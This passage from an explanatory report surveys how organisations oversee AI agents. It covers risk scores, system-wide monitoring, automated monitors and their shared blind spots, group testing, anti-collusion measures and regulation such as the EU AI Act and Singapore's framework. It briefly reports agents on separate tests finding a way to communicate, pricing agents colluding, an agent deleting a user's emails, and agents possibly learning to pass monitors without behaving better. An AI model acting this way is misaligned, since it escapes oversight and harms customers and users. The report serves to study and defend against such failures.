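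Forms also work less well between companies, because they may use the same word differently. A buyer's agent might treat the "deadline" as the day the goods arrive, while the seller's agent treats it as the day the goods leave the warehouse. Both agents would accept the form and have no reason to ask what the other meant by the word.

### How the controls shrink when other organisations are involved

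An organisation can require records and forms only from agents that it controls or that an agreement covers. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one where a single organisation governs every agent, one where several organisations share a set of rules, and one where nobody governs the whole system.

In one example, a company allows its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates over several days, the company realises it meant to allow only $10,000 and lowers the limit in its access system. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it agrees to a purchase above $10,000.

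In the original example, the seller is another company on an online marketplace. The same mistake would have different consequences if the servers came from the company's own warehouse, or from a seller the agent found on the open internet.

| What the company wants to do | Its own warehouse | A marketplace with shared rules | The open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the selling agent | Look it up in its own register | Look it up in the marketplace's register, if there is one | Rely on whatever identification the seller has chosen to provide |
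| Find out what happened | Read both agents' records | Read its own record and any that the rules require the seller to share | Read only its own record |
| Undo the purchase | Cancel it | Use a cooling-off period or the dispute process | Ask the seller or go to court |
| Test the agents beforehand | Test both together | Hold a joint test, if the rules provide for one | Test its agent against imitation sellers |

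The controls for finding out what happened and correcting it shrink fastest. The company can still control its own agent in all three settings, and in each one the agent would have prevented the mistake by checking its limit again just before buying.

Shared rules can restore some of what the company loses on a marketplace. For example, the marketplace could require both agents to confirm the terms before a sale and both companies to sign their records cryptographically. A signature shows that a company stands by its record and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the record was true.

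On the open internet, no organisation has the authority to issue identifiers to every agent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Someone who saw a hundred agents recommend a seller couldn't tell how many customers they represented.

Websites once had a similar problem proving their identity, and a free automated service called Let's Encrypt largely solved it. Reid and colleagues say that agents have no equivalent and that nobody can create one alone. Cancelling an identifier is also difficult without a central service that everyone consults. Current systems let identifiers expire quickly instead, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

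A company can also be wrong about which setting it is in. If it builds a customer service agent for people and a customer sends their own agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern and may not know about.

Reid and colleagues present these controls as options but don't measure how well they work. The three settings are most useful for showing a company which controls it can introduce alone and which need other organisations to cooperate.

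### Running totals of risk

A cumulative risk score extends the idea of a running total to actions that have no common unit.

In a simple version, a designer assigns points to each kind of action and makes the agent wait for a person once the total passes a limit. Suppose reading a customer's private file scores four points, emailing someone outside the company scores three, and the limit is six. The agent can do either one once, but doing both scores seven, so a person has to check before any private data leaves. However, reading two files scores eight, so the agent would also have to stop during ordinary work. If the designer chooses the points poorly, the score will either be useless or constantly interrupt the agent.

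Marín and Chaudhary propose a more elaborate system called RiskGate, which compares an agent's recent behaviour with its past behaviour. Its guiding principle is to allow an action only if:

*S ≥ U + SB + RG + ε*

*S* estimates how well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour. The next three terms estimate risks that are hard to see in a single action. *U* covers gradual changes in what the agent does, *SB* covers unequal treatment of different groups of people, and *RG* covers actions that mean something different as part of a sequence. The last term, *ε*, is a safety margin.

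RiskGate does not calculate this sum directly. It produces an index between −1 and 1 from three margins:

*index = 0.5 × drift margin + 0.3 × fairness margin + 0.2 × stability margin*

Each margin is 1 when the measured problem is absent, 0 when it reaches its limit and negative beyond that. The stability margin concerns RiskGate itself, which adjusts some of its thresholds as it gathers data. Separate rules check for suspicious sequences, which the index does not cover.

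Marín and Chaudhary examine a case of five $4,800 transfers to one destination. The three margins start at 0.941, 0.920 and 0.833, giving an index of 0.913. After four transfers, the index has barely changed. Transfers are a normal part of this agent's work, so measured drift is only 0.002, far below its limit of 0.085.

A separate rule based on a fairly simple running total then blocks the fifth transfer, with no contribution from the elaborate index. The rule applies when at least three transfers to the same destination are each below $5,000 but add up to at least that much. The third transfer already meets this condition, yet in the example RiskGate blocks only the fifth, after $19,200 has gone.

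The other example shows how an average can hide a problem. An agent that screens loan applications gradually starts to reject one group more often than the rest. The limit for the difference in rejection rates is 25 percentage points. After 300 applications, the difference is 15.6 points and growing, but the index, which averages three margins, is still a healthy 0.760 because the other two margins are fine. From the index's trend, RiskGate predicts that it will reach zero after another 1,219 applications, but the difference in rejection rates would pass its limit after only about 181 more. RiskGate therefore also tracks each margin separately, and in the example it responds to the growing difference at application 300.

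Marín and Chaudhary wrote the RiskGate software, but they did not measure how often it catches problems, how often it raises false alarms, how much it slows an agent or what it costs. Their two examples use assumed numbers in the equations. Marín and Chaudhary also rated RiskGate's coverage of 11 failures from an earlier experiment with live agents as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. The low rating was for a failure involving agents working together, because RiskGate monitors each agent separately.

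Parts of RiskGate's design also conflict. Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer false alarms to missed problems, but the component that learns some of the thresholds receives a penalty of 2 for a false alarm and only 1 for a missed problem, which encourages it to be lenient. The part that responds to warnings, however, can only tighten the limits, and a person has to loosen them. This makes it harder for an attacker to gradually weaken the system, but an agent restricted by mistake stays restricted until someone notices.

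The *SciTrace* checker still has the best measured result for judging whole sequences. It evaluated the full record directly instead of reducing it to a score.

### Watching all the agents together

System-level monitoring measures the combined activity of all agents. In the example of ten agents flooding a shared queue, it would show a total of 300 requests a second and could trigger a circuit breaker.

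Reid and colleagues also suggest mapping which agents send information to which others. Such a map might reveal problems that totals miss, such as many agents depending on one source, so that an error there would reach all of them, or agents with unrelated tasks starting to exchange messages. The second pattern would have been a useful warning at OpenAI, where agents on separate tests found a way to communicate.

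A company can build this kind of monitoring for its own agents if their records use consistent identifiers. Monitoring agents from several companies would require those companies to share data, which could reveal customers' details or business plans. The companies may also have other reasons not to share it. For example, if agents on a marketplace keep prices high, sellers profit at their customers' expense, so Reid and colleagues argue that the marketplace has to make monitoring compulsory.

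Nobody can see all the activity on the open internet. Researchers have suggested combining partial data from volunteers, but these methods are at an early stage. Monitoring is therefore weakest where an organisation knows least about the other agents.

### What automated monitors can and cannot do

Automated monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that check agents' actions or records and flag anything suspicious. Unlike people, they can keep up with agents. Anthropic could not have scanned its old transcripts by hand. Its classifier also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most human testers approved.

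Detailed analysis is expensive, however. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent about $300 on AI models for each transcript. That may be reasonable after a serious incident, but few companies could afford it for every task, so routine monitors have to be much cheaper and will probably be less thorough.

Judging a monitor requires knowing its false alarm rate as well as its detection rate. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. At two minutes per alert, checking them would take almost 34 hours. If the monitor still caught 90% of harmful actions but wrongly flagged only one harmless action in 10,000, it would raise about 19 alerts, which one person could check in 40 minutes. But making a monitor less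 sensitive usually makes it miss more harmful actions.

A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of this agreement is chance, because a question may have only a few plausible wrong answers, but the agreement is still a reason not to treat a second model as an independent check.

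Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and a monitor normally catches 90% of them, so ten get through. If the monitor has the same blind spot that caused 60 of the mistakes, it misses all of those and a tenth of the other 40, so 64 get through. A company that tested the monitor on a different agent's mistakes might never discover this. Using a monitor from another developer should help, though models from different developers also share some errors.

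Many monitors read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. This reasoning doesn't always match what the agent does, but Reid and colleagues consider it one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions. They warn developers not to reward or penalise agents in training according to what the monitor finds, because agents might then learn to pass the monitor's checks without behaving any better.

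Finally, someone has to act on the alerts. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack but let the test continue. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing less important agents when the workload exceeds it. This would keep the number of alerts low enough for people to examine, but it would make the agents less productive.

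### Testing agents in groups

Monitoring can detect problems only once agents are at work. To find them earlier, an organisation can test the agents together before using them.

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions in a closed environment, then gradually making the test more realistic. Testers should also introduce faults on purpose, for example by switching off one agent, delaying a reply or corrupting an intermediate result, and see whether the other agents contain the fault or spread it. It is also worth including a hostile agent, since in research that Reid and colleagues cite, one persuasive adversarial agent reduced the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points.

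Group tests need many runs because agents behave differently each time, even from the same starting point. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Anthropic's experiment on agents with incompatible tasks used 120 runs per model, which would leave a 30% chance of missing such a failure. Those runs lasted up to four hours each, so 300 could take 1,200 hours of running time.

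Testing one group of agents covers only that group. A company with ten agents could form 45 different pairs and 120 groups of three. It can't test every group thoroughly, so it has to concentrate its testing on agents that share data, money or permissions.

When other companies' agents are involved, the most realistic test is a joint one in a shared environment. Otherwise, a company can test its agent against imitations of the others, such as copies of its own agent. This is better than testing the agent alone but can miss important failures. For example, the driving models that had learned to pull over to opposite sides would each have passed a test against copies of themselves.

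Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues imagine a reservation agent that passes its tests on a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens of agents that use new strategies. The company would need to test it again even if nobody had changed the agent.

### Lessons from rules against human collusion

Competition authorities have long dealt with groups whose members collude at everyone else's expense. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers how five of the authorities' approaches might apply to AI agents: punishment, rewards for confessing, monitoring, market design and independent oversight.

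Punishment seems easy to transfer to AI agents, because a developer can build a penalty into an agent's training. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high. The researchers then penalised any program that charged more than the market average. As they increased the penalty, collusion fell almost to zero.

However, the researchers controlled how every program learned, which a marketplace can't do with its sellers' agents. A real marketplace would also need to allow for sellers that charge more because their products are better. It could ban an agent instead, but developers can easily copy an agent or change it slightly, and there is no agreed point at which a changed agent counts as a new one. A ban therefore has to apply to the company responsible, which requires reliable identifiers.

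Authorities also offer leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Such deals make it risky for cartel members to trust one another.

Leniency depends on the members knowing that they are colluding and fearing punishment. An agent that has learned to match its rivals' prices may have no secret agreement to confess, and agents rewarded for reporting others might make false accusations. Leniency would probably work better for the companies that run the agents, since they can fear a fine. But a company can only confess to collusion it knows about, so it would first have to monitor its own agents.

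Monitoring for collusion is difficult because similar behaviour doesn't prove cooperation. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could watch for sellers that raise their prices together, and suspend those sellers' agents. But the sellers might all be raising prices because their supplier did. To tell the difference, investigators would need to know the sellers' costs, or what prices would be under normal competition. Idowu and colleagues point out that for new uses of AI, nobody may know what normal competition looks like.

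Market design avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require anyone to prove collusion. The European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they might make later, since the announcements could help them coordinate. Similarly, a marketplace for agents could use sealed bids or delay showing agents their competitors' prices.

A delay can help because undercutting is more profitable when rivals respond later, as with the three shops. A delay works better in an auction than in a shop, where customers have to see the prices, so rivals can see them too.

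Restricting information makes it harder for agents to cooperate. Agents that share a delivery network, for example, have to exchange plans to avoid sending two half-empty vans to the same street. Idowu and colleagues also warn that limits on communication can make it harder for an agent to report collusion and can scatter the evidence that monitors need.

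## What laws and governance frameworks require

Companies can mostly choose whether to use controls like these, because few laws deal specifically with agents. The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act, but that duty doesn't apply yet and will cover only some agents. Voluntary guidance on agents deals more directly with speed, sequences of actions and interacting agents.

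### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for deployers, the organisations that use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

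- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

This list covers visibility, understanding and authority, but not time. A stop button could work perfectly and still take effect too late. Whether such a system would break the law depends on how courts interpret the word "effectively".

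Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve an AI system's actions in advance, though people often describe it as a "human in the loop" rule. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras. In most such cases, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act requires less of deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system as its instructions describe, and suspend it if it poses a risk. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties don't clearly oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. For example, the provider of a hiring agent might tell employers to have a recruiter reread 50 rejected applications a day. On this reading, an employer could appoint a qualified recruiter, watch for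 obvious problems and skip the daily check. Regulators might take a stricter view, since deployers also have a general duty to follow the provider's instructions.

### Which agents it covers, and from when

A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk. Agents that pay invoices, manage email or write software usually aren't, so Article 14 would not normally cover an agent like the one that deleted Summer Yue's emails.

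General-purpose agents are harder to classify because one agent might do all of these things. The European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer is not enough if other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertised its agent as useful for "every HR task" couldn't escape the rules by banning recruitment in its terms of service.

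If a customer gives an agent a new, high-risk purpose, the customer takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documentation and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk use.

Many uses of AI remain hard to classify. In a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses. Gardhouse and colleagues also ask whether an agent that trains a company's own staff belongs in the education category.

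Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.

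### Applying the Act to speed, sequences and interaction

Suppose a hiring agent rejects 600 applicants an hour and emails each one immediately. If a recruiter takes 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, 200 people will have received wrongful rejections. The agent has a stop button, and the employer can reverse the rejections by writing to the applicants again, unless it has already filled the job.

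Gardhouse and colleagues criticise Article 14 of the EU AI Act for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. The criticism is fair if the provider only adds a stop button to a fast agent, but the provider could also delay the effects of the agent's actions. If a recruiter's agent held each of its 200 emails for a day, the recruiter could cancel them all. Article 14 allows such delays but doesn't clearly require them.

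When a problem appears only across a series of decisions, the duty to monitor a system's operation is more useful than the power to override its output. For example, a hiring agent might reject 80% of applicants over 50 and 40% of younger ones. Each rejection might have a plausible reason, so a recruiter who reviewed the decisions one by one could easily miss the difference. This difference is arguably an anomaly that the recruiter must be able to detect, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention cumulative effects.

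The Act is weakest on interacting agents, because Article 14 concerns the oversight of one system. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand errors from their interaction with "other systems", which might make a provider test its agent alongside others, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for interacting agents' combined behaviour. Providers must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their system, but that link is difficult to establish if several companies' agents contributed.

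A separate code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models addresses interaction more directly, listing coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk that developers should consider. It suggests safeguards such as communication protocols for agents, but doesn't require any particular one. The code is voluntary, but following it helps developers show that they meet binding duties under the Act. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

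### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for companies that use AI agents. The first version had no section on systemic and multi-agent risks. The government agency responsible, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, added one in May after receiving feedback from more than 60 companies.

In the current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA recognises that agents can act too quickly for overseers to "detect and prevent unauthorised actions in real-time". It suggests setting rate limits and having the system refuse an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached.

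In multi-step tasks, IMDA is mainly concerned that an early mistake could spread to later steps. For example, an agent might invent an inventory figure, which could lead to excessive orders. Most of the approval checkpoints IMDA recommends apply to single actions, such as a payment or a permanent deletion. But it also recommends monitoring for unusual sequences of actions, which could catch a harmful combination of permitted steps.

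In one of its case studies, the company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the director's authorisation. The ceiling would catch many small overpayments that together exceeded the margin, but not an overpayment to one employee that was offset by an underpayment to another.

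IMDA describes how interacting agents can miscoordinate, conflict or collude. In its example of conflict, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. IMDA recommends structured messages between agents and limits on the memory they share. A company can impose these measures on its own agents, but IMDA acknowledges that outcomes are harder to test and anticipate when agents belong to different organisations.

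IMDA also tells companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long reviews take, to check whether human oversight still works. These figures are easy to collect but, like Claude Code's approval rate, they don't show whether reviewers would catch a dangerous action.

Before letting an agent handle internal IT requests, the software company Dayos scored each type of request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. A reviewer audits a sample of the automatic cases biweekly. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs, but the case study doesn't give the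 number of errors the audits found.

Companies don't have to follow Singapore's framework, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

### The cyber agencies' guidance and NIST

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They warn that agents can "outpace human monitoring capability", combine tools in unexpected sequences and interact in ways that become unstable.

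The agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks and human approval before high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided for itself could misjudge an action and skip the approval. The agencies also want software to check an agent's permissions at each action instead of once at the start. Checking each action would have stopped the purchasing agent that overspent because it missed the change to its limit.

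Another recommendation is that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The extra agents add less protection if they all run on the same model.

The agencies' best suggestion for interacting agents is System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts map the commands and information that pass between parts of a system, then look for ways these exchanges could cause harm even if every part works properly. Analysts could have used it to find the conflict between the instructions given to Anthropic's three agents before the agents started. The method is harder to use when nobody knows in advance which agents will interact.

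The agencies' general advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is more restrictive than any of these controls. Many companies already let agents do more than this, such as make payments. The guidance isn't binding, and much of it concerns attackers who take over an agent, not harm that agents cause by accident.

The agencies also refer readers to two documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, advises organisations to define how people will oversee an AI system and to have a way to switch it off. This advice applies to agents, but the framework doesn't specifically address their speed, sequences of actions or interactions. NIST's guidance on "zero trust" security tells organisations not to trust a program just because it is inside their network. Following that guidance can keep an agent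 away from data it shouldn't have, but it doesn't prevent harm from a combination of requests that are each permitted.

### A control score for military agents

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Writers on military AI often worry that the technology will leave commanders less time to decide, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) considers the broader problem that a commander may be present and giving orders but have little control over what the agents do. Sahoo identifies six ways this can happen and proposes a measure for each.

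| Failure | What goes wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the commander | How closely its interpretation matches the intended meaning |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does | The actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the commander's judgement | The largest gap between their levels of confidence in the same assessment |
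| Commitment irreversibility | Small authorised actions add up to something nobody can undo | How much of an "irreversibility budget" remains |
| State divergence | The commander's picture of the agent is out of date | The time since they last confirmed the situation |
| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to one another until people lose control of the group | The share of agents that still respond and follow orders |

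Commitment irreversibility is a form of action bundling, and cascade severance is a form of emergent coordination. Sahoo converts each measure to a number from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control), and the Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

*Control Quality Score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)*

The irreversibility budget works like a spending limit. Each action costs between 0 points, if someone can fully undo it, and 1 point, if nobody can. The measure for an agent is:

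*n₄ = 1 − points used / budget*

An agent that has used 1.45 points from a budget of 5 scores 0.71. A group of agents also has a shared budget. In Sahoo's example, eight drones each have a budget of 5 points, but the group's budget is 25, so they can't all spend their full individual budgets.

The score determines how much freedom the agents have. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks on the agents more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, they can take only reversible actions, and between 0.2 and 0.4 they need explicit authorisation for every action. Below 0.2, they switch to a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces the restrictions, so an agent can't exempt itself from them.

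Sahoo illustrates the system with a hypothetical mission in which the eight drones watch a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data, three of them accept it, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the supposed target, but one drone shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The score drops to 0.58, which restricts all the drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's mistaken beliefs, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

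The paper reports no other test, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need to be calibrated with real data. The invented numbers also have problems. One of the six measures, the remaining irreversibility budget, is 0.71 after the reset. It can't rise as the drones keep acting, so the overall score can't reach 0.86 unless someone adds to the budget, which the scenario doesn't mention.

The budget also conflicts with the response levels. Once an agent has used more than 40% of its budget, its score falls below 0.6 and the system limits it to reversible actions, so it cannot use most of its budget without a top-up. The commander's dashboard is meant to warn of a low budget only after the agent has used 70%.

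The lowest value alone determines the score, so the score doesn't capture the combined effect when two measures deteriorate together, although Sahoo writes that it does. At minute 28, the score would still have been 0.58 even if the drone had obeyed the correction completely.

None of the six measures compares the agents' speed with the commander's response time. The irreversibility budget still helps, because it stops a fast agent after the same amount of irreversible action as a slow one. However, the system gives the commander more to do, including stating a level of confidence in each key assessment. An enemy could also exploit the system by feeding it misleading data to lower the score and make working drones restrict themselves, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance".

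### Whether the law should require human approval

Some people want the law to require human approval for at least the most serious actions. The cyber agencies recommend such approval, and Osogami would have regulators limit how many steps an agent can take before a person intervenes. An approval requirement works however fast the agent is, is fairly easy for a regulator to check, and gives someone the authority to refuse. Without a legal minimum, companies would be tempted to remove approvals because they slow agents down.

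Critics reply that the requirement gives false assurance. Suppose 1,000 dangerous commands go first to a classifier and then to a person, and each catches the same share as in Anthropic's experiment. The classifier would block 890, and the person would catch about 15 of the other 110. A law that required only the person's approval would mandate the much weaker check. It could also leave that person to take the blame, as Passi and Singh warn.

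These critics would instead regulate how companies design and limit agents, and who pays for the harm they cause. Rules for US stockbrokers already work this way, but regulators would find it harder to write such limits for general-purpose agents.

Liability avoids that problem by leaving the choice of controls to the company. A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to find out which checks work. But this depends on someone tracing the harm to that company, which is difficult when agents from several companies interact. Liability is also a poor remedy for harm too large for any company to pay for, such as the extreme risks that concern Osogami.

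Mandatory approval is therefore easiest to justify when an action is rare, serious and irreversible, and the reviewer has enough time and information to judge it. People might judge two such actions a day better than Anthropic's testers judged a stream of coding commands. A law could require companies to prove that their reviewers catch planted errors, instead of only requiring a person's approval. It would still need other rules for harmful sequences of actions and harmful interactions between agents.

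### Which rules cover which problem

The stockbroker rule is the only one of these instruments that already binds companies to specific automatic limits, and it covers only trading.

| Instrument | Speed | Sequences | Interacting agents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Partly: a way to stop the system | Partly: monitoring for anomalies | No | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
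| EU code of practice for advanced models | Not specifically | Not specifically | Yes: developers consider coordination failures and collusion | No, but it helps developers meet binding duties |
| Singapore's framework | Yes: rate limits and refusal by default | Partly: monitoring of trajectories | Yes, mainly within one organisation | No |
| Joint cyber agency guidance | Yes: rate limits and approval gates | Partly: warns of unexpected sequences | Yes: analysis of the whole system | No |
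| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Not specifically | Not specifically | Not specifically | No |
| Control Quality Score | Partly: a limit on irreversible actions | Yes: a running total | Yes: a shared budget and a check on the group | No, it is a proposal |
| US rule for stockbrokers | Yes: automatic checks on orders | Yes: limits on totals | No | Yes, for brokers with market access |
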